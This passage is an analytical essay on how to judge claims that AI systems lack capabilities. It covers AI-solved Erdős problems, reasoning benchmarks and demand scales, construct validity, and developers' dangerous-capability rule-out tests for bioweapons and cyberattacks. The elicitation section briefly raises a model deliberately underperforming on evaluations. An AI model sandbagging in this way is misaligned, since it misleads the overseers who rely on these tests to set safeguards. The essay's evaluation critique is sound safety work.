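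FrontierMath Erdős provides better evidence on that question. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and seemed the hardest and most interesting. Each AI system worked alone in a published software setup, with one attempt per conjecture and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another, and the other four models resolved none. These two results refute the claim that no AI system can solve a serious open problem by itself.

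The failures were a poor guide to which problems could be solved. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and the total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Yet by 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had earlier tried and failed to resolve twelve of these. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

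According to the October release, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 published results cover roughly 9% of them. Leech and his co-authors report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days. All of this is consistent with the claim that current systems can't *reliably* solve open problems, if "reliably" means on most problems a user might choose.

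### Closed training data and the Refutability Gap

On 7 January 2026, three days after the solution to problem 728, *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argued that reports of AI systems making discoveries don't meet Popper's standard for scientific claims. The paper's main reason is that companies train their models on huge private collections of text, so when a model produces a proof, outsiders can't check whether the proof was in that text. Even if they could search it, that might not settle the question, because the proof could be there in another language or formulation.

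Recent events supported the argument, as people had announced several AI solutions since October that turned out to be in old papers. But those episodes also show that claims of novelty can be refuted. Another user took a few hours to refute the one about problem 333, using only a paper from 1977. Outsiders can't search closed data completely, so they can refute a claim of novelty when they happen to find an earlier source, but they can't rule out that such a source exists.

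The later results leave much less doubt. A copied proof could explain the unit distance result only if someone had already found the counterexample and written it down in a text that was in OpenAI's training data but that no specialist had seen. The problem was famous, with many papers about it, and mathematicians generally believed the conjecture was true, so a published disproof would have been news. An overlooked source is much easier to imagine for an obscure problem like 728.

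Nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 conjectures when Bloom chose them in August 2026. Epoch AI gives June 2026 as the latest published training cutoff of any model it had tested. This is earlier than all 17 solutions, so the models could not have learned them from training data. An older, overlooked solution could still exist, but Bloom would have to have missed it despite spending three years collecting such solutions.

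A model reciting one stored proof would presumably give the same argument on every run. Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, and on a first, superficial reading Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six. Its four proofs of conjecture 126 also used three distinct arguments. Its two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same, which is consistent with either reciting a stored disproof or working one out.

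Mossel also objects that companies update their models, withhold the prompts and don't report failed attempts. He asks them to publish the training algorithm, the data, the model and full transcripts. Some of these objections still apply. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results released, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only the same ten. The model was not public. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce most of the results or tell how much human guidance went into them.

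But these objections concern how the system reached a proof and how often it would do so again. They give no reason to doubt that the unit distance conjecture is false or that a model was the first known source of the disproof. Mossel's requirements are reasonable for measuring a capability, but too strict for refuting a claim that a system lacks it.

### New theorems and new ideas

A critic could accept all this and reply that AI systems still can't produce new *mathematics*, meaning new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom agree that a solution to an open problem may contain no new ideas. A famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

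The reactions to the October release show how hard it is to make this distinction. The mathematician Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He still calls those solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He also repeats the common observation that each mathematician has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them.

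The zeta function paper is similar. Leech and colleagues say it presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

If combining known methods doesn't count as new mathematics, many human papers don't count either. A critic who uses this standard should apply it to human work as a positive control. If most papers in good journals fail, the test can't show that AI systems lack something that working mathematicians have. This objection doesn't apply to a claim about the rarest kind of human work, such as founding a new field, but that claim is much narrower.

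### Narrowing a claim after a counterexample

People who claim that an AI system lacks a capability often respond to a counterexample by narrowing the scope of the claim. This is sometimes reasonable. After the October 2025 episode, for example, it was fair to insist that a problem is open only if no earlier work solves it, because mathematicians already used the word that way.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied such moves in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue first published in the 1960s. A teacher and students discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4.

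Another student replies that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron and offers a new definition that excludes it. Lakatos called this **monster-barring**. The formula survives, but only because the definition changes whenever someone finds an exception. In **exception-barring**, the students accept that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and restrict the formula to a safer class, such as convex polyhedra. This is more honest, though it may exclude cases where the formula holds. It also doesn't explain why the exceptions occur.

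Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. One proof of Euler's formula removes a face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. That can't be done with the hollow cube, because it has two separate surfaces. The improved theorem covers polyhedra that can be stretched flat in this way, including many that aren't convex.

"That isn't real mathematics, only recombination" is monster-barring if the critic first says it after a model has solved the problem. "AI cannot solve open problems outside combinatorics and number theory" is exception-barring. Bloom came close to exception-barring when he told Physics World that he knew of no interesting work by AI in category theory. His remark describes the record so far and names a field where others can look for a counterexample, but the word "interesting" leaves room to reject whatever they find.

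In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper held that a scientist may add an assumption to save a theory only if it makes the theory more testable. Narrowing a claim that AI systems lack a capability can't do this by itself, because a claim about fewer tasks always rules out less than the original. The critic has to add something, such as a reason why systems fail on the remaining tasks, that lets other people predict failures nobody has yet observed.

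Two questions separate a fair clarification from an evasion:

1. **Did the critic state the limit before the success, or did everyone already understand the word that way?** If so, the success was never a counterexample.
2. **If not, does the narrowed claim rule out some definite result that nobody has yet tested?** If it does, it is a legitimate new claim, but the critic should concede that the old one was false.

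A claim that fails on both counts is an evasion. Stating a limit in advance is not enough if the limit is too vague to exclude anything. The claim "AI will never show true mathematical insight", for example, is as hard to test now as it was in 2020.

Bloom's conduct passes this test well. He rejected the October 2025 successes under a definition of "open" that already applied. When he thought AI was mostly solving obscure problems, he named 68 he considered important, before anyone had solved them. He also accepted the unit distance result as a watershed. Apple's removal of the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles was a different kind of change because it discarded failures rather than counterexamples.

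A critic who says that a proof was probably in the training data and names the text, as the user did with Erdős's 1977 paper, has shown that the problem was outside the scope of the claim. A critic who says this after every success without naming any text is relying on an unspecified fault, like the evaluator who explains every failure by saying that better elicitation would have worked. That critic could still make the suggestion testable by predicting that models will solve none of a new list of problems that have no known solution and were chosen after the models' training data ends. Adamczewski and Bloom ran almost exactly that experiment, and Astra solved two of the problems.

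## Whether language models can reason

Researchers don't broadly agree on what counts as reasoning, and their published tests of it range from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad proofs. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others, so its scores can support both the claim that language models can reason and the claim that they cannot.

One good example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. *RIMO* (2025) reports its scores on two older tests, GSM8K and MATH, and on a new one made from International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes OlymMATH, a set of 100 easy and 100 hard olympiad-style problems with numerical answers.

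| Test | Type of problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Primary-school word problems | 90.5% |
| MATH | School competition problems | 90.2% |
| OlymMATH, easy half | Olympiad-style, numerical answer | 61.8% |
| RIMO-N | International olympiad, whole-number answer | 22.1% |
| OlymMATH, hard half | Olympiad-style, numerical answer | 13.3% |

Only the test population changes between rows, and the model stays the same. Readers will therefore conclude that the model can reason if they look only at the first two rows, and that it can't if they look only at the last two.

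### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, replaces the yes-or-no question with a measurement. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates every test item on 18 scales, including eleven for abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five for fields of knowledge.

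The other two scales cover things that make a task harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks or online. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Ten simple additions marked as a single item have more volume than one addition, but they don't require better arithmetic.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and three example items for every level. A puzzle about what follows from statements such as "all A are B" and "no C are D" might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

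The researchers then work out a model's ability on one scale at a time:

1. At each level of the scale, they keep only the items on which no other demand is higher.
2. They calculate how often the model succeeds at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results.
3. They take the model's ability to be roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences, so it has an even chance of succeeding on items at that level, a better chance on easier items and a worse chance on harder ones.

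An average score depends on the mix of test items, but an ability estimated this way mostly doesn't. Llama averaged 62% on the natural-science items. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding many copies of the level 5 items would lower that average to below 40% but leave Llama's estimated ability at 4.3.

The scales also explain the 14-billion-parameter model's scores. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues find that GSM8K falls at the low end of the reasoning scales and that a widely used selection from MATH falls mostly at levels 2 and 3. The easy half of OlymMATH is mostly around level 3 and the hard half mostly at level 4. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) sums up the finding as "AI can reason – but only to a point".

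An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so a model's score should drop most between the easier and harder halves of OlymMATH if its ability lies between them. The results fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 79.6% to 19.5%, while the smallest Qwen3 model fell only from 10.4% to 2.8%, because it could solve few problems in either half. A sudden drop therefore doesn't mean that a model has one kind of reasoning and lacks another.

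### Three negative claims from 2025

A language model could score low on a hard test because the test requires reasoning or because it requires something else, such as writing out a proof. Zhou and colleagues used their scales to check which was the case for several published claims.

The first claim comes from *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". Petrov and colleagues gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried every problem four times, and experts with olympiad experience marked each proof out of 7. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 attempts received full marks.

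Zhou and colleagues rate these problems at levels 4 to 5 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and attribute the low scores mainly to those demands. The markers' notes support this, since faulty logic was the most common error and most models were good at algebra. The problems required only moderate skill in written expression, and the markers gave partial credit.

I think the need to write proofs mattered more than this suggests. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 31.2% of the hard half of OlymMATH, which asks only for a numerical answer, but earned about 2% of the marks on the USAMO problems. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. On one problem, another model, QwQ, worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, but gave only 2 as its final answer.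 Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single final answer.

OlymMATH is a cleaner test of reasoning because nobody has to write or mark a proof. Sun and colleagues took the problems from printed books and magazines to reduce the chance that models had seen them, and concluded from the low scores that the benchmark "demands stronger reasoning abilities". Zhou and colleagues largely agree, because the hard half differs from the easy half mainly in its reasoning demands, though volume and atypicality are also slightly higher. The supplement isn't entirely consistent about how much these other differences matter, since a summary table lists OlymMATH among the tests whose difficulty comes partly from demands other than reasoning.

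A correct answer isn't always evidence of reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes guessed the right number without a rigorous argument, so the models' scores may overstate how well they reason.

The case against reasoning as the explanation for low scores is strongest for RIMO, which has two versions. RIMO-N asks for a whole number, and most of its problems are at level 4 on the reasoning scales, so low scores there probably do reflect reasoning demands. RIMO-P asks for a proof in steps, and a language model marks each step and stops at the first mistake. Models did worse on RIMO-P, but its reasoning demands are only slightly higher than RIMO-N's, while its demands for comprehension, monitoring one's own thinking and especially written expression increase more. Zhou and colleagues therefore reject the view that the drop is purely due to a deficit in mathematical reasoning.

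RIMO-P's automated marker may also be unreliable. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini mark its own USAMO solutions, it awarded them 19.5 points out of 42, while human experts awarded them 0.9. RIMO-P uses a different model and stricter instructions, so its marks could be too high or too low.

The scales also weaken some claims that models can reason. Developers often cite GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, as evidence of reasoning. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has a smaller share of items at level 4 for reasoning than the full set, and is harder mainly because it requires more expert knowledge. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about Apple's puzzles, where the larger versions mostly add volume.

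### Replacing "cannot reason" with a level

The scales make it possible to replace "this model cannot reason" with a graded claim:

*This model fails most items above level L on the logical-reasoning scale, when no other demand is higher.*

This claim has a definite scope because a rater can decide whether it covers an item before anyone runs the model. It also covers items that nobody has written yet, so other people can test it on new ones.

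Because "most" refers to a rate, testing the claim requires a sample. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 suitable items above level L. If the model's true success rate were 50%, it would have less than a 5% chance of solving 41 or fewer. A score of 41 or below is therefore good evidence for the claim, a score of 59 or above is equally good evidence against it, and scores in between are inconclusive.

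This precision depends on the ratings. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of items and then reach a consensus. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Some large disagreements remained. For one question about the results of fertilisation, the people rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

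An error of one level can matter a lot because the two halves of OlymMATH differ by about one level. Another possible problem is that GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested. However, Zhou and colleagues found almost no overall relationship between its rating errors and its failures, and ratings from another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave similar results.

### Objections to the scales

The choice of scales affects what counts as a reasoning failure. Zhou and colleagues treat "metacognition", which includes picking out relevant information and keeping track of several lines of thought, as separate from reasoning. Many people would call these skills part of reasoning. If they are, reasoning failures account for more of the drop from RIMO-N to RIMO-P. This is hard to settle from the ratings, because demands for abstraction, which Zhou and colleagues count as reasoning, correlate strongly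 with demands for metacognition.

One argument for these particular scales is that they predict which items a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues measure this by the probability that a solved item gets a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their ratings score 0.84 on average, compared with 0.73 for a single rating of overall difficulty, so the separate scales add information. But six of them predict almost as well as the whole set, and good predictions don't establish which demands should be called "reasoning".

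The predictions are also less accurate on unfamiliar material, where a graded claim would be most useful. When the researchers left out entire benchmarks and predicted the results on them, the average fell to 0.75, and to 0.69 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

A bigger problem is that the re-analysis compares existing tests, which differ in many ways at once. The USAMO problems rate high on reasoning, mathematical knowledge, volume and atypicality, so their ratings alone can't show which of these demands caused the failures. An experiment could separate them by varying one demand while keeping the others fixed. For example, researchers could give the same problem with and without requiring a proof, or with and without the relevant theorem in the prompt.

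The scales also provide little information about tasks above level 5. The collection has few such items, and the best models of the time still solved a fair share of those at level 5. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and give it half the total weight, so that every curve eventually falls. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on this artificial point. They propose adding a second set of levels, from 5 to 10+.

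That extension is overdue because newer systems have overtaken the models in these studies. Several now reach gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the source of the RIMO questions. In 2025, that level required 35 of 42 points. The negative findings therefore describe only the models that Petrov, Sun and their colleagues tested.

### Whether a reasoning test measures reasoning

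A test has **construct validity** if it measures what its makers say it measures. The construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to establish construct validity, and AI researchers have recently joined the debate.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts:

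- **Causal:** the attribute must really exist, and differences in it must cause differences in test scores. Denny Borsboom defends this view.
- **Inferential:** validity belongs to the conclusions that people draw from a score, and they must justify each step. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed this view.
- **Nomological:** the meaning of an attribute comes from its place in a network of relations to other attributes and to observable results. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed this in 1955.

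Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. On the causal account, researchers would have to find something inside a language model that is its reasoning ability and show that it produces the scores. So far, they have mostly identified mechanisms for much narrower behaviours, such as addition. The inferential account avoids this problem but offers little help in defining reasoning.

A network fills that gap by specifying what should accompany reasoning. In one widely used theory of human abilities, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, and people who are good at it also tend to have good working memory. Researchers would write down such a network before designing tests for its parts. Testing a language model on hundreds of tasks is easier than testing a person on that many. Freiesleben traces the idea of such networks partly to Hempel, who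 described scientific theories as networks in which laws connect the concepts.

Borsboom objects that relations of this kind rarely pick out exactly one attribute. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may simply have been too small, but also acknowledges that a network based on people may not fit language models.

Kearns (2025) warns in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that standard statistical methods for extracting "capabilities" from test scores often produce little more than a measure of model size. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on different tests rise and fall together. A network built on such correlations could look convincing without identifying reasoning. Kearns proposes a model that accounts for size separately and finds that it predicts results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on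 model size and performance.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) take the inferential approach in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with explicit assumptions, and that researchers need separate evidence for those assumptions. The linking hypothesis behind a negative test is one such assumption. In one of their examples, a competition to predict how young people's lives would turn out, every method did badly. Before concluding that life outcomes are unpredictable, researchers have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the participants.

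The network and inferential approaches seem to me compatible, and claims that a model lacks a capability need both. If a model fails a task because it lacks reasoning ability, it should also fail tasks that require equally difficult reasoning but little writing or specialist knowledge. Evaluators can use a network to derive this prediction, and the inferential approach requires them to check it before they blame reasoning for the failure.

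### When other demands hide an ability

Psychologists who study babies and animals have long faced this problem, because their subjects can't follow instructions or explain themselves. They distinguish *competence*, which is having an ability, from *performance*, which is showing it on a particular task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, recommends the distinction to AI researchers in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

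Her main example is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they lack this understanding. But searching also requires a baby to remember the toy and coordinate several movements.

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman removed those demands in an experiment with five-month-olds. The babies watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then placed a box behind it. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped on reaching it, which suggests they expected the box to still be there. If this interpretation is right, Piaget's test detected the ability about four months too late.

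Mitchell describes a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank in which small language models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Yet the probabilities they assigned to the sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Mitchell's own research on visual puzzles, models sometimes stated the correct rule but applied it wrongly because they had misjudged the size of the picture.

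An easier test can also make subjects seem to have an ability they lack. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful behaviour. Another group later noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. A 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Evaluators who remove a demand from a test therefore need to check that they haven't introduced another way to pass.

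The ADeLe method only partly accounts for extra demands. When Zhou and colleagues estimate logical reasoning at level 4, they exclude items with any other demand above 4 but keep those with several other demands at 4. A model may fail such an item because of the writing or specialist knowledge it requires, and the failure will still lower its estimated reasoning ability. Zhou and colleagues recommend building new items with high reasoning demands and low demands of every other kind. They found only a few such items in their collection and say they are difficult to write.

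## Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. If the model scores low enough, the developer concludes that it is below a stated danger threshold. Developers rely on this conclusion, called a rule-out, when they decide which safeguards a model needs.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a public report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished two kinds of test. A rule-out test sets a performance target, and if the model misses it, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't yet have the dangerous capability. A rule-in test aims to show that a model has crossed the capability threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they typically involve a human uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who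 don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

The argument for a rule-out has the same form as the flame test:

1. Any model that could give dangerous help would pass these tests.
2. This model fails them.
3. So this model could not give dangerous help.

The linking hypothesis in line 1 is harder to check than the chemist's, because nobody can test a model by having it help build a real weapon. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks, such as answering virology questions or planning a laboratory procedure. They also have no model known to be above the threshold, so they usually use human experts as positive controls.

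The scope of the claim depends on the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger protections to higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, a model met the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The help was measured against what they could achieve with the tools available in 2023. Anthropic was mainly concerned with long, multi-step projects that often fail, rather than with single facts.

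The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published tests were almost entirely biological. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on government institutes to analyze that risk. A US government agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results.

### Why Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

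Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related information. The company said in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model needed these protections. Under its policy, an inconclusive result leads to the same protections as a positive one, because the company must apply them unless it has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the capability threshold.

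These were the main published results for the ASL-3 threshold:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: planning to acquire a bioweapon | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
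| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on bioweapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better on 17 | Better on 17 |
| Four tests of laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the capability.

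This was a sensible reading of a small trial. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. At the extremes of these margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12), a range that includes both thresholds.

No model could have reached the 5× threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement. A result below 5× is therefore no evidence that a model lacks the capability. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

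The virology tasks gave stronger evidence of danger. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one task and between the two lines on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers said the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before.

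Other results suggested that the model was less dangerous. Everyone in the uplift trial made critical errors, and the Deloitte specialists found mistakes in the model's advice that would have stopped many people from succeeding. The results were mixed, and Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". They ask whether the tests support the decision to activate the protections. Anthropic's policy allowed it to activate them without showing that Opus 4 was dangerous, if the tests left the question open.

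The decision about Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. Anthropic released it under the lower ASL-2 standard, which means it considered ASL-3 ruled out. But Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's own rules call for more evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold, which is true but doesn't rule out ASL-3. The uplift trial and the expert review support the decision better, although Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable.

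Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. The comparison would rule out dangerous capabilities in Sonnet 4 only if Anthropic knew that Opus 4 was below the threshold, which it couldn't establish.

### What the human baselines show

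If a test for a capability works, a positive control (a system known to have the capability) should pass it. Anthropic's 33-question bioweapons test probably fails this check. A system exactly as good as the experts, with an even chance of beating them on each question, would score 16.5 on average and have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of reaching the threshold of 27. Opus 4 scored 17, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold of concern, but we would expect about the same score from an expert. Ties would raise an expert's score somewhat, because questions on which the system matches the experts also count toward the threshold.

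Stein-Perlman calls the thresholds for this 33-question test and for the uplift trial "absurd". Anthropic itself considered the test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. The test still clearly illustrates a false linking hypothesis, namely that a model scoring below the threshold can't help a novice. Someone with an expert's knowledge would almost certainly score below it, yet could presumably help a novice.

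The virology questions with images have a much more reasonable threshold, the experts' average score. But every Claude model Anthropic tested passed it, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had judged below ASL-3. Anthropic therefore called the test saturated. A saturated test can't rule anything out because line 2 of the argument is false. Passing the test doesn't establish that the models are dangerous either, since a model might answer virology questions well without being much help in a laboratory.

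As Anthropic describes it, the uplift trial had a control group without Claude, which showed what novices can do alone, but no positive control. A third group advised by a human specialist would have shown how novices perform with dangerous help under the same conditions. If that group had also made critical errors within two days, the errors of the people using Claude would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

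### A precaution by OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it treated the system as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

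A few months earlier, OpenAI had reached the opposite decision about its model o3. Stein-Perlman reports that OpenAI considered its models "on the cusp" of giving novices this kind of help but still below the threshold. It published results from four biology tests. The first was close to saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline. OpenAI didn't explain how these results led to its conclusion, or what results would have changed it.

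The developers of ChatGPT Agent and Opus 4 applied the safeguards without first proving that the models were dangerous. Under this approach, a developer has to show that a capability is absent before leaving a model unprotected, and a negative result from a weak test is not enough. The drawback is that the safeguards may be unnecessary, and the classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions.

### Elicitation and the second "for every"

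A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. Let D be the set of dangerous tasks and E the set of ways in which the people covered by the threshold could use the model, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. A rule-out then says:

*For every task x in D and every method e in E, the model fails x when someone uses e.*

A single success with any method in E refutes this claim. Running more tasks with the same prompt covers more of the tasks in D but no other methods in E. If a model fails 300 tasks in a row, the upper bound of about 1% on its success rate applies only to the method the evaluator used.

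Better elicitation can greatly increase a model's test score. Stein-Perlman describes cybersecurity tests on which Meta got a score of 5%. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and got 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model didn't have dangerous capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was true, but its tests hadn't given it good reason to believe it.

Scores can also differ more between evaluators than between models. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had previously measured 0.51 for the older version. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Even so, anyone who saw only Anthropic's figures would have underestimated what the older model could do with a different setup.

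Google DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Repetition alone can raise a score this much. A model that solves a task on 15% of its attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

An evaluator should count a system's best attempt only if a user could recognise it. In AI research, a user can often run several programs and keep the one that works best. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers. Anthropic considered the average more realistic, because someone planning an attack couldn't tell which answer was right. The argument is reasonable for questions that are hard to check, but it wouldn't apply where an attacker could easily test an answer.

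E also has to match the people the threshold describes. A method that requires a government laboratory doesn't belong in a claim about novices. But novices can copy prompts and software that experts have published, so evaluators should not limit E to what a novice would invent. Anthropic ran its four tests of laboratory biology without search or bioinformatics tools, which left out methods that many science graduates could use.

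Even careful elicitation may miss a model's best performance. Anthropic often tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. On one of the long virology tasks, the final versions of the Claude 4 models did better than the helpful-only ones, although evaluators would expect the helpful-only versions to do at least as well. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case its failures would be weak evidence about what it can do.

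### Whether the reports support their conclusions

Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes developers for publishing results and conclusions without connecting them. For example, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people past the main obstacles to making a weapon, but it published results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or stronger but still safe.

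Some of the reports on cyberattacks have the same gap. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI didn't say what score would be dangerous. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved one easy network challenge and one of three medium ones, whereas Sonnet 3.7 solved none of the four. Four challenges are far too few to rule out a dangerous capability, because even a score of zero is compatible with a success rate of up to 53%.

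Stein-Perlman wants companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and thinks this should be easy. A commenter on the article defended the high thresholds, arguing that existing tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little practical use. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't help rule a capability out. If the tests measure the capability poorly, missing a very high target is also poor evidence that the capability is absent.

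In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe because it can't perform a dangerous task. They used cyberattacks as their example. The developer first identifies the ways a model could cause unacceptable harm, then derives proxy tasks from each one, decides how to run the tests, and connects the results to the main claim.

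Each of these steps depends on an assumption that could be wrong even if the others hold. The developer may have overlooked a route to harm, chosen proxy tasks that a dangerous model could fail, or run them with poor elicitation. Writing the steps down lets critics see which assumption to challenge. For Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions, they would challenge the link between the 27-question target and the ability to help a novice.

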